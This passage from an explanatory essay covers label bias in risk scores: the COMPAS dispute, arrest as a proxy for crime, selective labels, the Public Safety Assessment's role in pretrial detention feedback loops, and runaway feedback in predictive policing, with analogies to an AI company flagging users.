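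An automatic rule that restricts an account after three flags doesn't meet the condition at all. A second classifier would help only if it had information the first one lacked. If both classify the same flagged messages without the rest of the conversation, they are likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement would be weak evidence about Ruth.

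## COMPAS and the use of arrest as a measure of crime

Testing a risk score requires comparing it with what people later did. Nobody records every crime, so American courts usually compare scores with later arrests. The best-known dispute about this practice concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product developed by Northpointe (now equivant). Its main score estimates the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime within two years.

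In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The developer, equivant, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It keeps the formula secret, so defendants can't check how their answers affect the result. Journalists often describe COMPAS as having 137 inputs, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those items measure a person's needs and aren't used in the risk score.

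### What ProPublica found in Broward County

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with public criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The main results cover 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

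| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low-risk.

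The developer, equivant, relied on the bottom row. A defendant rated higher-risk has about a 60% chance of a new arrest whatever their race, so the rating means roughly the same thing for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. ProPublica accepted the 60% figure but replied that the wrong predictions still affected the two groups unequally.

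The company's standard is reasonable, but COMPAS did not meet it when men were compared with women. Among people rated high risk, about 61% of the men and 48% of the women were arrested again within two years. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the rows of the table constrain one another. Let p be the share of a group with the recorded outcome, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then, for any score and any group,

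FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In a group of 1,000 people with p = 0.5, 500 have the outcome. If the score misses 40% of them, it correctly flags 300. If 60% of its flags are right, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is 40%.

If p is lowered to 0.4 and the other inputs stay the same, the score correctly flags 240 of the 400 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 without it, a false positive rate of about 27%. The score finds the same share of true cases in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable, but people without the outcome are flagged about 1.5 times as often in the group with the higher p.

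If p, the rate of new arrests, differs between groups and the flags are equally reliable, the groups must therefore differ in their false positive rates, their false negative rates or both. The only notable exception is a score that never flags anyone wrongly. In Broward County, the difference in p accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates. Putting the White rate of new arrests into the formula and keeping the other figures for Black defendants lowers their false positive rate from 45% to 27%, close to the 23% that ProPublica found for White defendants.

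The formula doesn't determine which measure of fairness a court should use. Reliability matters to a judge who has to act on the rating, but a harmless defendant has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova shows how differences in that rate lead to unequal treatment when a higher rating brings a heavier penalty. If each higher-risk rating led to 30 extra days in jail (an invented figure), harmless Black defendants in Broward would serve an average of 13 extra days and harmless White defendants 7.

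But the false positive rate also depends on who is in the group. Suppose the police arrested another 1,000 Black residents who posed no risk, and COMPAS correctly rated them all low. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, but the people rated wrongly would be no better off. A company could lower its own false positive rate in the same way by counting millions of users who only ask for recipes.

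Both sides also depended on p, the overall rate of new arrests, which ProPublica had calculated wrongly. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the data set kept too many people with new arrests because ProPublica did not apply its two-year cutoff to them properly. Correcting this lowers p from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The reliability of the flags changes more. If the error rates stay the same, the formula gives a drop from 61% to about 52% in the share of higher-risk ratings followed by a new arrest.

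### Arrest and offence

A more basic problem is that p measures arrests, so it leaves out people who commit crimes and don't get caught, and includes people arrested for something they did not do.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how many hidden reoffenders (people who reoffended without a new arrest) it would take to change the conclusions about COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the hidden reoffenders were all White. They then supposed that 12% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, about enough to make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal.

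Although unequal rates were the reason for the disparities, assuming equal rates made them larger for most of the possible ways to distribute the hidden reoffenders among the scores. ProPublica's counts show why. If the hidden reoffenders had the same mix of ratings as other White defendants without a new arrest, most of them had low ratings, and the White false negative rate would rise from 48% to 54%. If they had the same mix as White defendants with a new arrest, the White false positive rate would fall from 23% to 16%. In both cases, COMPAS would be more lenient towards White defendants than it appears.

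The company's defence is also sensitive to hidden crime. If just 20 of the more than 2,000 White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, and all 20 had a score of 8, COMPAS would fail a standard statistical test of whether each score means the same for both races. This is a worst case, because the researchers placed all 20 where the races already differed most, and failing such a test does not mean that the difference is large. But nothing in the arrest records rules it out.

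Hidden crime also makes the score's accuracy uncertain. Its AUC, the accuracy measure that the Allegheny developers reported, was about 0.69 for White defendants. If 12% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. The range is wide because the calculation makes no assumption about who the hidden reoffenders are.

Judged by arrests, a score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to have the opposite bias, overestimating the risk of White offenders. The bias would disappear if about 7% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest while every Black reoffender was caught. If more had escaped, the score could underestimate White offenders' risk. An agency that used arrests to correct the score might therefore introduce a bias.

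### Who gets arrested for violent crime

Whether the hidden reoffenders are mostly White depends on the crime. Surveys suggest that White Americans use and sell drugs at least as often as Black Americans, but police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crimes, police seem more likely to arrest White offenders. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

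| Offence | Arrest rate, White offender | Arrest rate, Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the gap comes from where people live. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. Police in and around Nashville made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, arrest rates were similar for the two races, but about half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender happened in Memphis. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help officers.

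These findings weaken the common assumption that arrests for violence are a nearly unbiased measure of violent crime, but they don't establish that police treat White offenders more harshly. Once the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the racial difference was mostly small, and its direction depended on which cases they included. The data also leave out unreported crimes. A national survey found that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

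For a risk score, the difference between cities may matter as much as the difference between races. A person who commits a simple assault in Nashville is twice as likely to be arrested, and so to have a record of it, as a person who commits one in Memphis. A score trained on both cities would tend to underestimate risk for the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. Since many scores also use earlier arrests as an input, the same distortion can affect both the inputs and the predicted outcome.

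### How an extra input can make a score worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) showed that adding information to a risk score can make it worse when the label is biased. Developers usually assume that more information can only help, because the software will ignore useless inputs.

Suppose two men each have two past arrests. Police catch half of all offences in the first man's district and a quarter in the second man's, so their records suggest about four and eight offences. People change, so suppose their future totals are closer, at five and seven offences. The first man can then expect 2.5 arrests and the second 1.75. A model that predicts arrests will use the district to give the first man the higher score, even though he will commit fewer offences. Without the district, the model would score them equally because they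 have the same number of past arrests.

In general, leaving out an input makes the score better at predicting the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, that input rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the other inputs and Z the extra input. Including Z does harm when Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs. (The proof also assumes that the best prediction of the label is linear in Z.) A model trained on the label then uses Z to move the score in the wrong direction for the true outcome. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to add more inputs holds.

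A developer can calculate a feature's covariance with the label, but usually not with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, and had to simulate the crimes that nobody observed. Leaving out the area of arrest improved the predictions under some assumptions about crime in heavily policed areas and made them worse under others. This is a reason to be cautious about using location, but not evidence that courts should always ignore it.

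Their medical example is stronger because the data included a direct measure of need. Health systems use scores to choose patients for extra care, and many of these scores predict future spending, which tends to be lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. The example compared two models trained to predict spending. One used 150 inputs, including race and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

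This is another reason to question the permanent inputs in Allegheny County's child welfare score. Dropping them made the score very slightly worse at predicting children's removal from their homes, but it may have made the score better at predicting harm to children. Finding out would require testing the score against a label such as hospital injuries.

### What nobody learns about people in jail

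Arrest records also have a gap for people in jail, who have little chance to commit a new crime outside it or to miss a court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. Labels are selective when someone's earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

Suppose a judge detains 60 of 100 defendants with high scores, and police later arrest 10 of the 40 she releases. The arrest rate among those released is 25%. If she had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 60 were arrested again, to 70%, if all of them were. The 25% rate may not hold for the whole group, because she may have released people who reassured her in ways no record shows, such as by coming to court with a parent and an employer.

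Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 and a strict one releases 80. A researcher removes the 10 with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 90 and compares the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The comparison is fair because the court knows what happened to everyone in both groups. But the method can't test a policy of releasing more people than the most lenient judge does, and it provides no information about defendants whom every judge would detain.

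Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used the same differences between judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. They estimated that choosing whom to detain by predicted risk could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. A missed court date is a better label than an arrest because the court knows about every missed date.

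Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found a way to use randomised trials to evaluate how a risk score affects judges' decisions, without knowing which of the detained people would have reoffended. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains the method for a wider audience. In a hypothetical trial, defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and judges see a score for only one group. Judges release 700 people in each group. Later, 100 of those released without the score reoffend, compared with 80 of those released with it. Because the groups were assigned at random, each contains about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. The judges who saw the score must therefore have detained about 20 more of those people and about 20 fewer people who would not have reoffended.

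The trial can compare judges who have a score with judges who don't. If the score made the decisions by itself, the trial could only put limits on how well it would do. The judge detained some people the score would have released, and the trial can't show what they would have done if released. The more of these people there are, the wider the limits.

More recent work hasn't removed this uncertainty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits on accuracy and fairness for cases where the judge may know something missing from the records. It gets exact answers only by assuming that the judge's choice is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same records, and that everyone had some chance of release. A judge who considers the parent and the employer breaks the first assumption.

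The difficulty grows when the score determines whose outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a lender, school or court that retrains its model on the people the model accepted. In one example, everyone the model accepts turns out well, and the cases that could correct it never enter the data. Each round of retraining can therefore only confirm the model, and its only parameter goes to the highest value allowed.

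Sometimes an institution also guesses the missing outcomes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data in which untested patients count as healthy. If doctors test one group more often, that group will look sicker, and a model trained on the data could amplify the difference. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted every unreviewed user as harmless. Suppose two equally large groups of users each contain 20 people who misuse the assistant. If reviewers catch half of them in one group and a tenth in the other, the records will show 10 misusers in the first group and 2 in the second, and a score trained on those records will make the first group appear five times as dangerous.

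### When a company checks a score against its own bans

The COMPAS findings apply to an AI assistant if "misuse" in the company's data means that the company previously flagged or banned the account. Checking the score's accuracy then measures how well it agrees with past enforcement. The findings matter much less for a filter tested on conversations labelled by independent experts, although the results of such a test may not reflect how the filter performs in ordinary use.

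An invented example shows how misleading the check could be. An assistant has 10,000 users who are pharmacists, like Ruth, and 10,000 who are accountants. Each group includes 10 people who misuse it. Because questions about drugs look suspicious, the company has banned 100 pharmacists and 20 accountants. It then tests a new score against those bans.

| | Pharmacists | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Real misusers | 10 | 10 |
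| Past bans | 100 | 20 |
| Accounts the new score flags | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged accounts with a past ban | 60 | 12 |
| Flags that appear right | 60% | 60% |
| Flags that could really be right, at most | 10% | 50% |

The new score treats both groups equally by the standard COMPAS's developer used in the Broward dispute, yet at least 90 of the 100 flagged pharmacists have done nothing wrong. More inputs, such as how often a user mentions drug names, would probably make the score match past bans more closely, but could make it worse at finding misuse.

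The company could get a better label by having people review a random sample of accounts, including ones it has never flagged. Reviewers would have to judge the conversations without seeing the score, earlier flags or any past penalty. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome even for a group too small to train a model, since these data can still show whether an input helps or harms.

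Serious misuse is so rare that a random sample would mostly miss it. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, reviewing 10,000 accounts would turn up about one. The company could instead review a tenth of the high-scoring accounts and a thousandth of the others, then count each reviewed high-scoring account as ten and each of the others as a thousand. The estimates would still be rough, because a single attacker found in the low-scoring group would count as a thousand. Strangers would also have to read the private conversations of people whom nobody suspects. That intrusion is a reason to keep the sample small and remove names.

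Even careful reviewers can judge only what a user wrote, not what she goes on to do. Outside records, such as a conviction or a hacked company's own investigation, come closer to measuring actual harm. But they would have selective labels too if the police mainly investigated users whom the AI company reported. The most useful cases would be those discovered without a report from the AI company, including attackers whose accounts it had never flagged.

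For mild restrictions, the company could also run an experiment in which it lifts the more sensitive filter early for a random group of flagged users. Reviewers who don't know about the change could then compare these users' later conversations with those of users still under the filter. No responsible company would do this with someone who seemed to be planning an attack, but the risk is small for a pharmacist whose questions about morphine doses set off a filter. If the company already assigns flagged accounts to reviewers at random, it could use the differences between lenient and strict reviewers, as researchers did with judges. When a lenient reviewer gets an account that only a strict one would have banned, the account stays open and the company can see what its owner does next.

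## The Public Safety Assessment and the effects of pretrial detention

After an arrest, an American usually sees a judge within a day or two, at a hearing that may last only a few minutes, according to Dobbie and Yang's *The US Pretrial System* (2021). The judge can release the defendant, demand cash bail (money he loses if he misses court) or hold him in jail until the case ends. Many courts give the judge a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Unlike COMPAS, which has a secret formula, the PSA is a public points table, so anyone can work out how one stay in jail could raise a person's next score.

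### Nine factors and three scores

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The tool predicts whether a released defendant will miss a court date, whether police will arrest him again before the case ends, and whether they will arrest him for a violent crime. It uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and the criminal record, and does not use race or gender.

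The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the assessment. A felony is a serious crime, and a misdemeanour is a less serious one.

| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
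| Another charge still pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
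| Earlier sentence of at least 14 days in jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

Software converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. Both scores start at 1. The score for missed court dates rises by one at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 points, and the score for new arrests rises by one at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points. The third total produces only a "violence flag", at 4 points or more. Each county decides which release conditions go with which scores, and the judge can depart from the recommendation.

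Defendants can check a PSA much more easily than families could check the Allegheny child welfare score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to include the person's result on every factor in each report. A defence lawyer who is at the hearing and has time to read the report can challenge points given for a conviction her client never had.

### Which points expire

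A missed court date loses most of its points in the table after two years. One missed date in the past two years adds 2 points to the missed-court total and 1 to the new-arrest total, and two missed dates add 4 and 2. After two years, both cases fall to 1 and 0. The remaining point is permanent, so a hearing someone missed at 19 still counts at 60, as much as one missed three years ago.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) counts convictions and jail sentences no matter how old they are, so a shoplifting conviction from 1995 adds the same point as one from last month. A conviction counts even if the state no longer treats the offense as a crime of that grade. The points disappear only if a court overturns the conviction or expunges it from the record.

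Other parts of the score can fall without anyone intervening. A defendant loses the 2 points for youth on turning 23, and the 3 points for a pending charge when that case ends. The PSA also gives no points for an old arrest that led to no conviction, which is an important protection against being scored on unproven police suspicion.

The developers weighted each factor by how strongly it was associated with later missed court dates and arrests, and a person with an old conviction may well be riskier than a person with none. That could justify permanent points for a conviction, but it doesn't explain why a conviction should count the same after thirty years as after one, when old and recent missed dates are already scored differently. Retraining the score with older convictions discounted would show how much accuracy it loses, as the Allegheny auditors did when they removed that tool's permanent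 inputs.

The manual's rules also preserve some mistakes. A missed date counts even if the defendant says he was in hospital, and even if no record confirms that he received the summons. If he had two cases before the same judge at the same hour, one absence counts as two, which on an otherwise clean record raises the missed-court score from 1 to 4 instead of 3. Staff may tell the judge about the hospital or the double counting, but they may not change the points, so each later judge has to hear the explanation separately.

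### One arrest, two histories

Suppose police arrest Tom, a 30-year-old with no record, for shoplifting. He has no points, so both of his scores are 1, but the judge still sets bail at $500, which he can't pay. After three weeks in jail, he accepts an offer to plead guilty in return for a 20-day sentence, which he has already served, and goes home that afternoon.

A year later, police arrest Tom again for another nonviolent offence. He now has 1 point on the missed-court total for having a conviction. On the new-arrest total, he has 1 point for the misdemeanour and 2 for the jail sentence. Under the manual, a sentence of "time served" counts if it was for 14 days or more. His scores are 2 for missed court and 3 for new arrest.

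If the first judge had released Tom and the prosecutor had later dropped the charge, both scores would still be 1. His behavior up to the first hearing would have been the same in both versions. The table compares these two histories with three others. Each pair of numbers gives the missed-court score and then the new-arrest score, assuming nothing else is added to his record.

| After the first arrest | Next arrest one year later | Next arrest five years later |
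|---|---|---|
| Jail, guilty plea, 20-day sentence | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Jail, guilty plea, 5-day sentence | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Release, charge dropped | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Release, one missed court date, charge dropped | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Release, case still open after a year, then dropped | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

Release doesn't always lead to a lower score next time. If Tom is released and misses a hearing, his missed-court score a year later is higher than if he had stayed in jail and pleaded guilty. If his first case is still open when police arrest him again, his new-arrest score is the same as in the first row. But the points from a missed hearing or an open case mostly shrink or disappear, while the points from a guilty plea stay.

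The second row shows how much the length of the sentence affects Tom's score. A plea after five days adds 1 point to his new-arrest total and a plea after three weeks adds 3, although the longer wait might only mean that the court was busy. The assessment counts the sentence rather than the time he serves, so a 20-day sentence counts in full even if the jail releases him after ten days for good behaviour.

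The score ratchets up in this way, but it soon stops rising. If Tom goes through the same sequence again, with another stay in jail and another plea to a nonviolent misdemeanour, he gains no points, because the points depend only on whether he has ever had such a conviction or sentence. A felony conviction would add 1 more point. The number of incidents matters only for violent convictions and recent missed court dates, and both counts have low caps.

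Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, used a bail schedule that proposed $500 for a minor misdemeanour charge against someone with no record. It added $500 at a time for more serious charges and for each earlier conviction, up to $5,000, so a second guilty plea could raise the next bail above the amount proposed after the first. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) describe this schedule in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* and study what happened to the people kept in jail under it.

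### Does detention cause convictions?

In the Harris County data, 79% of detained defendants were convicted, compared with 56% of those released. This gap is weak evidence on its own that detention leads to convictions. Detained defendants had an average of 2.1 prior misdemeanours, compared with 0.9 for released defendants, so prosecutors may have had stronger cases against them.

Heaton and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using 380,689 misdemeanour cases from 2008 to 2013. They compared defendants who got out within a week with those who did not, among people who faced the same charge and bail amount and were similar in age, criminal history, neighbourhood and other respects. Detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty and 43% more likely to be sentenced to jail. Their sentences were nine days longer on average, more than double those of similar defendants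 who were released.

People who can find $500 may differ from people who can't in ways the records miss, so the researchers also compared defendants by the day of their bail hearing. Relatives find it easier to come and pay at the weekend, so defendants with a Thursday hearing got out somewhat more often than those with a Tuesday hearing, although the two groups faced the same bail and had similar records. This comparison is less precise, but the researchers again found that detention led to more convictions.

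Like the New York City bail study, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the near-random assignment of defendants to strict and lenient bail judges, but they measured how detention affects the verdict. Using data on more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, they estimated that pretrial release lowers the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points. The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) reports that release lowers the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 points, so most of the effect comes from pleas.

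25% of Harris County's 56% is also about 14 percentage points, so two very different methods give nearly the same result. Dobbie and Yang report similar findings from New York City, Pittsburgh and the federal courts. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023) summarises a review of 57 American studies that links detention to harsher outcomes on every measure except whether prosecutors reduce the charge.

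This evidence doesn't establish that the extra convictions are wrongful. Some people who plead guilty in jail are presumably guilty and would otherwise have escaped conviction because a witness lost interest. The PSA counts the conviction either way. The loop only requires that two people who did the same thing can end up with different records because one of them could pay bail.

The judge method is also limited because it measures the effect only on defendants about whom judges disagree. They make up roughly 13% of the sample and more often face minor and nonviolent charges. The estimate therefore applies to someone like Tom, but not to a man accused of murder, who would stay in jail under any judge.

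### How many points detention adds

The Harris County results suggest that detention would raise the next new-arrest total of a person with no record by roughly half a point, on a scale that runs to 13. For every 100 such people, detention would produce about 14 extra convictions, which add 1 point each, and about 17 extra jail sentences, which add 2 each, for a total of 48 points. Sentences shorter than 14 days would lower this estimate, but the effect on convictions was about twice as large for people with no earlier charges in the county, which would raise it.

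The average defendant's score barely changes, but a minority of defendants gain up to 3 points that last for life. Evaluators who report only average scores could easily miss the loop.

Tom also gets a second score only if police arrest him again, and detention affects that too. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention lowers the chance of a new arrest before the case ends by 18.9 percentage points, but raises the chance of one afterwards by 12.1 points. They suggest lost work as a reason. Three to four years after the hearing, detention had lowered the chance of having a formal job by 9.4 points, a quarter of the rate among released defendants. In Harris County, detained defendants had about 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanour charges after 18 months than similar defendants who were released.

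Detention does protect the public for a while, and it gets people to court. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang estimate that it lowers the chance of a missed court date by 15.6 percentage points. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for minor offences. The programme cut their hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with a small, statistically insignificant rise in new arrests. Under the PSA's rules, the extra missed dates would usually add points to a person's score too. Most of those points would expire after two years, but one would remain permanently. A reform of this kind would therefore raise some people's scores and spare others a conviction.

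Harris County later changed its bail system after a court order. In the Arnold Ventures interview *More Research Showing the Success of Harris County's Misdemeanor Bail Reform*, Heaton says that misdemeanour defendants became less likely to plead guilty or go to jail, while the felony courts changed little. Arnold Ventures, which also developed the PSA, supports bail reform, but the result is what one would expect from the earlier study.

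### Which links researchers have measured

The loop has four links: a high score leads to detention, detention leads to a conviction, the conviction raises the next score, and the higher score leads to detention again. Strong evidence from several places supports the second link. The third follows directly from the points table. The first and fourth both depend on whether judges act on the score, but at different arrests.

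Neither the Harris County study nor the one in Philadelphia and Miami follows a person through all four links. Both measure what happens after a detention, but they don't recalculate the person's PSA score at the next arrest or check how the next judge used it. The random assignment of judges would be a good way to study all four links. Researchers could take people with no record who drew a strict or a lenient judge at their first arrest, calculate the score of everyone who was arrested again, and see which group spent more time in jail the second time. They would have to account for detention's effect on who is arrested again.

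### Whether judges follow the score

Kentucky has the longest experience with pretrial risk scores. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score, initially one that predated the PSA, and made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar White defendants.

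*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks calculated the score in every case and numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the case number determined whether the judge saw the score. The judge then chose between release on a promise to return and cash bail. Cases entered the trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Early results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

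*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports from the same trial that seeing the PSA's recommendation did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in some cases, whether or not they had seen it. The recommendations alone would generally have done worse than the judges.

One county's judges may not be typical. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) adds simulated judges with various biases to the Dane County data and measures how much they would shift the trial's estimate. Utah has since held a second randomised trial, in which defendants did not know whether their judge had the PSA. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the Utah data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone.

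If judges mostly ignore the score, the loop is weak. Detention raises the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points. If Tom's higher score raised his chance of detention by 2 points (an invented figure), it would cause about 3 extra convictions in every 1,000 such cases. Child welfare screeners also weakened the effect of a score by overriding it.

But a judge who ignores the PSA can still read Tom's record and may set higher bail because of his conviction, so the loop can continue without the score. Harris County's schedule worked this way, using a list of bail amounts instead of a prediction. A trial that hides the PSA from half the judges can't detect this, because both groups see the conviction. It measures only the effect of adding the score to the record, and most of the problem may come from the record itself.

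### Scores from before the reforms

Many courts now send text messages before hearings, and Dobbie and Yang cite evidence that these greatly reduce missed court dates. This suggests that many defendants had forgotten their dates or never knew them. A risk score based on data from before the reminders would then overstate the risk of releasing defendants. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson call such outputs "zombie predictions" because they reflect conditions that a reform has already changed.

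For example, suppose that 30% of people with a missed-court score of 4 used to miss a hearing, and that reminders lower this to 15%. The score may still rank people correctly, since those with a 4 may remain more likely to miss court than those with a 2. But a 4 now corresponds to half the risk it did when the county decided that a 4 calls for cash bail. If judges keep detaining people with a 4, the county also won't find out how many of them would now come to court, which is the selective labels problem again.

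A county can test the PSA on its own recent cases, as Bernalillo County in New Mexico has done. If the test shows that people who score a 4 now pose less risk than they used to, the county can change the release conditions for that score. It can't change the points, because the PSA's terms of use forbid altering the factors, their values or the scales. Someone who missed a hearing before the county sent text reminders therefore keeps the point permanently, even if a reminder would have brought him to court.

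### When records follow the police

Tom's loop works through one person's file. A mathematical model shows how a similar loop can mislead an institution about a whole district. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that decides where to send police by looking at where they have recorded crime. They reduced the problem to an urn of coloured balls, with one officer and two districts, A and B:

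1. The urn starts with some red balls for A and some black balls for B. Each ball is a recorded crime.
2. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the district of that colour and puts the ball back.
3. If he finds a crime there, he adds a ball of the same colour.
4. The next morning he draws from the new mixture.

Even when both districts have the same crime rate, the officer usually doesn't end up dividing his time equally, as he should. If he starts with one ball of each colour, his long-run share of days in A is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100%. After a few early finds in A, he goes there more often and finds more, and he learns nothing about B on the days he stays away.

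With unequal rates, the district with more crime eventually gets all of his time, however small the difference. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the right share for A is 10/21, or 48%, but the model ends at zero. The reason is in the formula for the next ball. With n_A red balls and n_B black ones, and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

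The counts n_A and n_B should not be included, since they reflect where the officer has been. If the urn holds 90 red balls and 10 black ones, 89% of new balls will be red, even though B has more crime. The share of red drifts down slightly with each new ball and never stops at 48%.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. By a rough calculation from the same formula, starting with one ball of each colour, A would typically still get more than a fifth of the visits after a million recorded crimes. When the rates are this close, early chance events matter far more in practice than the final result.

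Neither of two seemingly natural remedies fully works. The first is to let records expire. Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day, using estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California. When the busiest district was paired with the second busiest, it should have received 57% of police time, but it still ended up with nearly all of it because new records from the same district replaced the old ones.

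The other remedy is to add crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the officer is. In the example above, if reports get half the weight and match the true rates, the model's formula sends the officer to A 46% of the time, close to the correct 48%. But that assumes residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police, which the Memphis and Nashville figures give some reason to doubt.

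Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard records from each district in proportion to how often police patrol it. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and finds a crime on one day in ten in both. He records nine crimes in A and one in B. If he discards each record from A with a 90% chance and each from B with a 10% chance, he keeps 0.9 of a record from each on average, and the districts correctly look the same. Giving records less weight the more often police patrol the district would have the same effect.

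They also tested the correction on PredPol, a real policing program, over 300 simulated years with Oakland data. Without the correction, PredPol's predictions swung widely from one run to the next. With it, they stayed near the right shares but were still very noisy. The simulations assumed that police who visit a district find crime at its true rate. If officers overlook an offence in one district that they would record in another, the correction will reproduce that difference.

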